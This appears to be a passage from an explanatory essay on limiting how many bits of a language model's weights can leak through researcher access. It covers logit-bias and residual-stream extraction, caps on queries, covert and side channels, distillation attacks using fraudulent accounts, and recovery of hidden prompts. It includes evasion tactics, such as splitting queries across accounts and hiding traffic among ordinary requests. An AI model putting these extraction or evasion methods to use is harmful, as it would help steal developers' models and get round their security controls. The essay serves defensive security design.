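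New extraction methods also work on replies collected earlier, as Ito and colleagues showed with small networks. A developer that relies on demonstrated leakage rates therefore has to guess how far they will rise while the weights are still worth stealing. If they might rise tenfold a year for three years, the limit on access should be 1,000 times lower than today's rate suggests.

Deleting old replies would reduce this risk. Hurel and colleagues list contracts that require researchers to destroy data, rules for storing and retaining transcripts, and a ban on "distillation-style" logging. These measures depend on researchers keeping their word and on nobody hacking them before they delete the data.

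A limit based on the ceiling never has to come down when someone publishes a better attack, but it may be much stricter than current attacks justify. For small networks that return only a label, the best known attack extracts bits at about 1/78,000 of the ceiling rate, so a limit based on the ceiling would allow about 1/78,000 as many queries as one based on the demonstrated rate.

### What a 1% budget allows

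The table divides the 1% budget for the example model by the ceiling of each kind of reply. It counts 16 bits per number, except in the first two rows.

| What the researcher receives | Ceiling per reply | Replies within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | 17 bits | 660 million |
| One 32-bit score | 32 bits | 350 million |
| Residual stream of one token after one layer | 131,072 bits | 86,000 |
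| Full logit vector for one token | 2.05 million bits | 5,500 |
| Residual stream of one token after every layer | 10.5 million bits | 1,080 |
| Weight gradient for a one-token prompt | 178 million bits | 63 |

A researcher who wants the residual stream after every layer can have it for 1,080 tokens, or about two pages of text. The residual streams for about 108,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, could in principle reveal all the weights.

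Some interpretability projects use far more tokens than the 1% budget allows. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. In 2024 OpenAI trained one on GPT-4's activations using 40 billion tokens, about 460,000 times what the budget allows for even a single layer of the example model.

Smaller projects fit easily within the limit. A researcher who trains a probe on 10,000 labelled prompts, using one residual-stream vector from each, receives 1.3 billion bits, which is about 0.1% of the size of the stored weights.

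The developer can also keep the activations on its own servers and run the researcher's analysis there. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on one layer of the example model, would have about 1.07 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they come to 1.5% of the model's stored bits, so sending the researcher the finished autoencoder would exceed the budget. If the autoencoder stays on the server too, the service could return the 50 strongest features for each token, with 16 bits to identify each feature and 16 for its strength. At 1,600 bits per token, the budget allows about 7 million tokens.

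Many experiments need only one number from each run, such as the probability of a dangerous answer, the score from a probe, or the change in a logit after activation patching. A million 32-bit replies carry at most 32 million bits, or 0.003% of the stored weights. This limit holds even if the researcher writes the scoring code and that code can read the weights, because she could copy at most 32 bits of them into each reply.

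Full logits are a borderline case. The budget runs out after 5,500 vectors, before the 8,192 needed to reveal the rules connecting the logits. But if a developer decided that the output matrix, which holds 1.5% of the stored bits, wasn't worth protecting, each vector could reveal at most 131,072 bits about the rest of the model, and the budget would allow about 86,000 vectors.

A ceiling on leaked bits can therefore work for text, single scores, short lists of features and modest samples of activations from one layer. But it would stop most of the research that needs bulk exports of activations or weight gradients. For that research, a developer has to run the analysis on its own servers or limit access some other way.

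### A cap on logit-bias queries

One defence that Carlini and colleagues discuss against their logit-bias attack works by counting equations instead of bits. It allows at most

T = h̃ / 5

biased queries for any one prompt, where h̃ is a width that the developer picks. At five logits per query, an attacker gets at most h̃ logits for each prompt.

A model with a width of 2 shows why this could work. Each new prompt adds two unknowns, the two numbers in its final vector. Two logits give the attacker two equations, which are only enough to account for those unknowns. A third logit gives her an extra equation, which contains information about the output matrix. If she never gets a third logit for the same prompt, she can't learn the rules that connect the logits, however many prompts she sends.

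Carlini and colleagues' mathematics implies that the cap hides a width of h̃ or larger, although they write that it hides a width of h̃ or smaller. If the cap allowed three logits per prompt, an attacker could see that the replies from a model of width 2 lie in a plane, and so find its width. To protect the example model, the cap must be at most 8,192 logits, or 1,638 queries, per prompt.

The cap doesn't help when the attacker already knows the final vectors, because every logit then gives her a useful equation. She knows them when a company retrains only the output matrix of a public model.

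Carlini and colleagues see several problems with the cap themselves. One is that the threshold must not depend on the model's true width, or anyone who discovered the threshold could work out the width. A company whose models range in width from 1,024 upwards would have to use the cap for the narrowest, which is 204 queries per prompt. A leakage budget has the same problem. If a developer announces a limit of 1% and a researcher finds that hers is 1.4 gigabytes, she can calculate the size of the model. One fixed limit for all models would avoid this. (It wouldn't hide the width from anyone who receives raw activations, because she can count the numbers in a vector.)

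The service would also have to record every user's queries and add them up across accounts. Otherwise an attacker could open ten accounts and get ten times the allowance. But a shared count creates a privacy risk. Someone who sends a prompt for the first time and finds its allowance already used up would presumably learn that another customer has sent it.

These last two problems are much smaller for a few vetted researchers than for millions of customers, because the developer knows who the researchers are and can keep a log for each. Hurel and colleagues also recommend security screening of staff, credentials that expire automatically and checks for dormant accounts, all of which would make a count more reliable.

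The developer would still need one leakage total for everyone with access, because researchers might share their data or a thief might hack several teams. If ten teams split the 1% budget equally, each can read the full residual stream for only 108 tokens. Replies from different versions of a model also count toward the same total if the versions share most of their weights.

Carlini and colleagues also propose a defense that doesn't require a service to remember earlier queries. The service can refuse any query that combines a logit bias with log-probabilities, because their attack costs about ten times less when an attacker can use both. A ceiling on bits doesn't capture this difference. Setting a bias lets the user choose which token a log-probability describes, but doesn't change how many bits the log-probability takes up.

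### Limits in bits per second

Computer security had numerical limits on leakage decades before language models. In December 1985 the US Department of Defense issued criteria for judging the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Its section on leakage, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, covers programs that pass on information in ways the security policy forbids. For example, a program that can read secret files might keep a shared disk busy to signal a 1 and leave it idle to signal a 0. A second program, without access to the files, can read the message by timing its own requests to the disk.

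The guideline calls a channel's rate "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, about the speed of many computer terminals at the time, because a system hardly seems secure if secrets can leave as fast as ordinary output. Rates below one bit per second are acceptable in most settings, since removing such channels can be very expensive. Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

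These limits apply to a channel's maximum rate, so they resemble leakage ceilings. They were workable partly because developers could find and measure the channels. The higher security ratings required developers to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the most each could carry. Slowing a covert channel often slows ordinary users too, so the limits also allowed for their needs.

However, the limits don't depend on how large the secret is. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in about two minutes, but 1% of the example model's weights would take 358 years, or 3.6 years at 100 bits per second. An interface that returned three 32-bit scores each second would stay just under the "high" mark, while one that returned one token's full residual stream each second would exceed it 105,000-fold.

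The timing of replies also matters to a leakage budget. If a reply can arrive at any moment within a second, and the researcher can time it to the nearest microsecond, the delay can carry up to 20 bits, more than the 17 bits in a sampled token. Carlini and colleagues assume their attacker learns nothing from timing, but they cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server recovered the sizes of all a model's hidden layers. A developer that runs researchers' code next to the weights could release the results on a fixed schedule, so that the delay carries no information.

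### Secrets that are only a few bits long

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, object to judging a channel by its capacity, the highest rate it can sustain over a long time. They describe a channel that sends bits without error but takes twice as long for each one as for the one before. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two and the third takes four. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is

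n / (2ⁿ − 1),

which falls towards zero as n grows. The channel's capacity is therefore zero, yet it sends a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks.

Logit queries similarly reveal most of what they can about the output matrix early on, and eventually reveal nothing more. A developer who looked only at the long-run rate would miss the theft of the whole layer. A cap on total leakage, such as a leakage budget, avoids this mistake.

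A cap on the total still doesn't protect a short secret such as the model's width. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can find a width of h from slightly more than h logits per prompt, without the full logit vectors. For the example model, that means about 8,200 logits from each of about 8,200 prompts, or 1.1 billion bits, which is a tenth of the 1% budget.

Moskowitz and Kang propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It states how long a message may leak, in how much time, and how accurately. A developer could apply it by listing a model's short secrets, such as its width, number of layers and any hidden instructions, and deciding separately which a researcher may learn. The limit on accuracy matters more for the weights, because eight bits of each 16-bit number may be enough for a thief.

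They also show that slowing a channel down can burden honest users. In their example, a database accepts an update only if every user with a copy agrees. A spy with access to secrets can signal a 1 by rejecting an update and a 0 by accepting it. The system can hide the signal by making other users reject updates at random. With 15 users who each reject 10% of the time, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per update, down from one bit. But an honest user then needs nearly five attempts on average to make one change, even without a spy. Adding noise to a model's logits involves the same trade-off between reducing leakage and serving honest users.

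Their preferred solution is to redesign the system by placing a device they call the pump between a low-security program and a high-security one. The pump stores each message from the low-security program and acknowledges it after a random delay based on the high-security program's recent average response time. They report that this makes it very hard to leak even a small message quickly, and that it doesn't slow honest users. A service that returns a probe's score instead of the activations behind it also protects the secret through its design, and an evaluator who only wanted the score loses nothing.

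### Limits on the number of measurements

Cryptographers have studied a problem closer to model extraction. In a side-channel attack, an attacker works out a secret key from physical signs of a computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it uses. *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), by Köpf and Basin, calculates how much uncertainty about the key remains after each number of measurements when the attacker chooses each measurement based on earlier results. This gives a curve rather than a single rate. For the neuron with two weights, the remaining uncertainty falls from 8 bits to 3.3 to zero.

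A curve like this would be a much better basis for a limit than a ceiling would be, because it leaves out repeated information. Köpf and Basin applied their method to cryptographic hardware. Analysts know exactly how such hardware works and can calculate or approximate how different keys would affect a measurement. Doing the same for the example model would mean comparing the replies of an astronomical number of possible sets of weights.

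*Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (Backes and Köpf, 2008) extended this approach to attackers who don't know the messages the device processes. It analysed blinding, a common defence that randomly disguises a message before the device works on it. Blinding slowed the leakage, but an attacker with enough measurements still got all the information. Adding noise to a model's replies could fail in the same way if a researcher can keep sending new prompts.

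A limit on the number of measurements can hold if the secret changes often enough. Backes and Köpf give the example of a session key, which a system uses for a limited time and then replaces. If the system uses each key 1,000 times, an attacker gets at most 1,000 measurements of it. A model's weights are harder to replace, because retraining from scratch is expensive and most of what a thief has learned usually remains useful after fine-tuning.

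Backes and Köpf write that computing power doesn't usually limit a side-channel attacker, so security often depends entirely on how much information she can gather. Köpf and Basin note that she must both extract information about the key and recover the key from it. For large language models, by contrast, the second step may be the main obstacle. Someone with a few million tokens of residual-stream data may have enough equations to determine the weights but no known way to solve them. A ceiling doesn't account for this obstacle, so it remains safe if someone finds a way to solve the equations but is very strict until then.

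In the bounded-retrieval model in cryptography, designers make a secret key enormous, perhaps many gigabytes, and assume that an intruder can copy only a limited amount of it before someone stops her. The honest user's computer reads only a small part of the key each time it uses the key, so the system stays fast. The designers then prove that the system remains secure as long as the intruder has copied less than the limit.

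Model weights are also enormous, but nobody designed them so that a partial copy would be useless. A cryptographer can spread a system's security across the whole key, so that 10% of it is no use to an attacker. An attacker who copied 10% of a model's weights might have several complete layers, or a rough version of every weight. The size of the weights makes them slow to copy, but it doesn't provide the security proof that bounded retrieval relies on.

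### Limits on outbound data

AI developers already use the size of weights as a defence against intruders. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are so large, an intruder has to send out an unusual amount of data, which gives the company a chance to notice and block the transfer. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, for example, copying the example model's 141 gigabytes would take 16 days. (This limit is an illustration, not Anthropic's figure.)

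The company doesn't need to work out what each outgoing bit reveals, because the limit covers all outgoing data. This suits the threat of an intruder who can read the weights, since she can use every outgoing bit to send them and may steal as much as the limit allows. The same limit will usually overestimate what a researcher learns from ordinary queries, because she can't use every bit this way.

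A cap on total outgoing data works badly for a popular public service. About 67 billion sampled tokens could hold all the example model's weights, and a service that sends out a billion tokens a day would reach that total in about 67 days. Researchers could use a separate system with its own connection and limit, because a few people running experiments would produce far less data.

The access frameworks don't propose a budget in bits for researchers, but some of their controls could help enforce one. Hurel and colleagues list "no-export environments", where researchers can work with sensitive material but can't take it away. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of what each visitor did, and rooms at the company's offices for reading confidential documents. A developer could relax a no-export rule slightly to let researchers take out a fixed amount of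 data, and enforce the limit by measuring the size of every file that leaves.

The measurement would have to count everything the researcher receives, including error messages and charts. A one-megabyte image can hold 8 million bits, nearly as much as the full residual stream of one token. About 1,400 such images would use up the 1% budget. If the developer redrew each chart from a short table of numbers, it could count only the table's bits, perhaps a few thousand, against the budget.

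## Harms that a count of weight bits misses

A leakage budget protects only a model's weights, and a competitor can copy what the model does without learning any of them.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest way is to collect the teacher's answers and train the student to write them. A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for each token,

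KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90% and "a" 10%, and the student gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.33 bits. It falls to zero when the probabilities match.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of distilling its Claude models without permission. By its own count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Over 13 million of the exchanges came from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic also reported that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model.

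A bit count would have missed much of this. The estimates here assume that each reply had 1,000 tokens and that Claude was the size of the example model. DeepSeek's replies could have carried at most 2.6 billion bits, less than a quarter of a 1% budget. MiniMax's replies would have exceeded that budget about 20-fold, but Anthropic could have detected this only if it had known that the accounts belonged together. The average account sent about 670 prompts, and its replies could have held 0.001% of the stored weights. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

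### How much logits and activations help a copier

Distillation would be a stronger argument against internal access if a student model learned much more from logits or activations than from text. The evidence is mixed. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found text much more effective in one test. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on school maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to pass this skill to a student that started from the original Qwen3-0.6B, and repeated the test with a model trained to write code.

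| What the copier received | Student's maths accuracy | Share of the maths skill recovered | Share of the coding skill recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest logits | 8.8% | 12% | 46% |
| All logits | 26.9% | 56% | 44% |
| Written answers | 43.0% | 96% | 100% |

The student models that learned from logits were trained on the teacher's predictions for the questions, but not on its worked answers. Someone who can add a token to the prompt and query again can get those answers too. A student model trained on both answers and logits for maths recovered 103% of the skill, slightly more than the 96% from answers alone, though results varied by two or three points between runs.

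The student learned the most from the answers, which held very few bits. The copier used 2,000 answers. If each ran to 256 tokens, the limit in the maths tests, together they could hold at most 8.8 million bits, or 0.09% of the size of the teacher's stored weights. Four full logit vectors from the same model can hold more. However, the student began as an exact copy of the teacher's starting point, so the secret was smaller than the whole model, and Nie and colleagues caution that results may differ when the two models don't match.

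Logits save a copier much more work when the student model writes its own answers and the teacher returns a log-probability for each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that this method raised a student's score on competition maths from 60% to 70% with 9 to 30 times less computation than more training on written answers would have taken. The comparison relies on an extrapolation to 2 million prompts, and part of the saving comes from letting the student practise on its own mistakes.

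*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compares training on text and on logits more directly, by measuring how much of a planted backdoor passes from teacher to student. Relative to students with no teacher, training only on text increased the backdoor behaviour 77% as much as training on logits did in one setup, and 49% as much in another. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) points out that logits are less convenient when the student splits text into different tokens than the teacher does.

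Activations seem to help distillation less than logits do. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that student models trained to match a teacher's hidden states as well as its logits did 2–3% better than students trained on logits alone. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) also got their best student by combining the two, while a student trained only on hidden states failed badly.

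A leakage budget therefore ranks replies in nearly the wrong order for distillation. The 1% budget for the example model allows 660 million tokens of text but only 1,080 tokens of the residual stream after every layer. The best defense of budgets is that the model's text is already on sale. A vetted researcher who reads activations gives a competitor little that a paying customer couldn't get, so distillation is mainly a reason to monitor text queries, whoever sends them.

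### A good copy needs fewer measurements than an exact one

Even a thief who wants the weights may not need their exact values. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) studies this for an attacker who measures how much power a chip uses while it runs a model. As the chip multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, its power use depends on how many stored bits flip at each step. For each weight in turn, the attacker predicts the flips that every plausible value would cause across many inputs and keeps the value that best fits the measurements.

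A simulation tested this attack, without measurement noise, on an image classifier with about 550,000 weights. After 5,000 measurements, each covering one run of the model, the copy was about as accurate as the original, at 84.45%. Some of its weights were still wrong after 150,000 measurements, so exact recovery takes more than 30 times as many measurements as roughly matching the original's accuracy. The same kind of attack needs fewer than ten noise-free measurements to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method.

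Rounding causes much of the gap. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has reached a running total of 812. Whether the next product is 0.34 or 0.35, the total stays at 812, so the attacker can't tell which weight produced it. For the same reason, using the wrong weight does almost no damage to the copy. Other weights can't be recovered because their input is always zero, so they don't affect the output.

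This attack doesn't give a rate for researchers' queries, because the attacker needs physical access to the chip. It also gets much harder as networks get deeper and measurements get noisier. For a classifier with 21 layers, 200,000 noise-free measurements weren't enough to produce even a working copy. In another network, 12 million measurements with realistic noise recovered only about a third of the first layer's weights exactly.

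A developer who based a limit on the number of measurements needed to recover this classifier exactly would have allowed at least 30 times too many to prevent approximate recovery. Qaiss and colleagues also found that a thief who had recovered only the early layers could train the rest with much less data than a new model would need. Both results support setting the fraction f in the budget argument well below one, but neither shows how far below.

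Agreement between two models is also poor evidence that their weights match. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, made copies of small networks that gave the same label as the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. Agreement remained high when a version of the method with less inside information got more of the neurons' signs wrong. (Their method had access to the originals' gradients and activations, so it isn't a realistic attack.)

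### Bits of unequal value

A model's width takes only about a dozen bits to record, yet OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish it. The last few bits of each weight in a billion-weight model take far more space but may be useless to a thief. A developer could try to count bits according to how much they help a copy of the model work.

For small errors, the damage to a copy is roughly

damage ≈ ½ Σᵢ hᵢeᵢ²,

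where eᵢ is the error in weight i and hᵢ measures how sensitive the model's loss is to that weight. (This leaves out the effects of errors in combination.) Each new bit about a weight halves its error and so removes three-quarters of the remaining damage. If a thief starts with no bits about a weight, the first bit removes 75% of the damage and the eighth removes only 0.005%. Under a weighted count, the first bit would therefore cost about 16,000 times as much as the eighth.

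The sensitivities hᵢ depend on the test used to measure them. A weight that matters only for a rare and dangerous skill will appear unimportant in a test on ordinary text, so a developer would have to measure hᵢ on the skills it wants to protect.

A bigger problem is that a ceiling doesn't show which bits a reply reveals. To be safe, the developer must assume that every leaked bit is one of the most valuable. The 1% budget for the example model could then reveal the first bit of 16% of the weights, or the first eight bits of 2% of them. Weighting would make the limit stricter, but the developer couldn't allow more access without showing that certain replies reveal only unimportant bits.

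Some bits in a reply are also more useful than others for distilling the model. Ryskulov and colleagues trained a student on only the 100 highest of the teacher's 128,256 logits for each token, and its training loss was almost the same as with all of them. Those 100 logits and their positions take about 3,300 bits, or 0.2% of a full vector. A developer who cuts a logit reply to its top 100 values therefore removes nearly all the bits but may barely slow distillation.

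Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, show that if training compares only the relative probabilities of the top tokens, such a student isn't trained on how much total probability to leave for the other tokens. In one test, the teacher gave those other tokens 2.2% of the probability, while the student gave them 7.8%. In their experiments, though, this mattered less than the choice of teacher and student.

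### Replies that nobody can read yet

A ceiling counts every bit in a reply, even bits that no known method can decode. A critic can reasonably object that the ceiling stops useful research today to prevent an attack that may never exist.

The case for caution is that researchers can keep replies. Storing a teacher's outputs is already normal in distillation. Ryskulov and colleagues saved the teacher's logits once and used them for dozens of training runs. Khanbayov and Kurban describe storing the teacher's final vector instead. For the open model Qwen3-8B, this takes 8,192 bytes per token, compared with 303,872 for all the logits. Anyone who knows the output matrix can calculate the logits from the stored vector later. The same vectors work for several students and for training methods the person storing them hadn't planned to use.

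Suppose a developer knows of no attack on the residual stream and allows 100 times the 1% budget. A researcher can then save the residual stream vectors after one layer for 8.6 million tokens. These vectors can hold as many bits as the model's stored weights, although they depend only on the layers up to that point. If someone discovers three years later how to extract weights from the vectors, the developer can't take the data back.

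The weights may be worth much less by then. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that fears competitors can therefore accept some risk to old models. This argument is weaker for safety, since a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so after a better one comes out.

A developer could apply the ceiling to data that researchers take away, and a looser limit, based on current methods, to data that they analyse on the developer's servers. The developer can tighten the second limit when a better attack appears. It should also record what each researcher takes away, so that it can work out what a new attack would reveal from those files.

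### Secrets other than the weights

A service that runs an open model has no secret weights to protect, but its prompt may be confidential. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) studies an attacker who tries to recover a hidden prompt from log-probabilities. At each step of the reply, the attacker reads about as many log-probabilities as the model has hidden dimensions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) compares what text, top logits and hidden states reveal about an input, and treats hidden states as the most revealing.

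A 1,000-token prompt takes at most 17,000 bits, and one residual-stream vector from the example model can hold 131,072. Both are tiny compared with a leakage budget. Researchers who write their own prompts learn nothing new by recovering them. The risk arises when researchers study real customers' conversations, or when the developer adds hidden instructions to every prompt.

Replies can also reveal training data. Language models can memorise passages from it word for word, especially ones that appear often, according to *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so no useful limit on weight leakage would keep a model from revealing one. Replies can help people misuse a model even when they reveal nothing about its weights.

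### What a budget needs alongside it

If a developer can show that the replies a researcher receives hold too few bits to reconstruct the weights, that finding is still correct even though distillation is possible. But the limit covers only weight reconstruction, so the remaining bit budget doesn't measure how safe the next query is.

Guarding against distillation requires controls on how people use the text a model produces. Anthropic lists classifiers that look for suspicious patterns, tools that find coordinated accounts, and the sharing of technical indicators with other companies. It also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. A programme for outside researchers could become another such route if the developer doesn't check who is applying.

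Distillation will be hard to detect from query patterns when the user is an evaluator. Anthropic describes the signs of distillation as a huge volume of prompts in a few areas, with repetitive structures, aimed at a model's most valuable skills. An evaluator testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks may send thousands of similar prompts about that skill. The developer could agree on a test plan with her in advance and look for departures from it, instead of comparing her with ordinary customers. A contract could also forbid her from training models on the replies.

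A strict cap on text would be a poor substitute, because two thousand answers were enough to copy a narrow skill from a small model, and an evaluation can easily need more than that.

To protect the other secrets, the developer can keep customers' conversations out of research data, remove confidential material from hidden instructions, and screen replies for memorised personal details. It also needs its usual safeguards against misuse, or an agreed exception for tests that require removing them.
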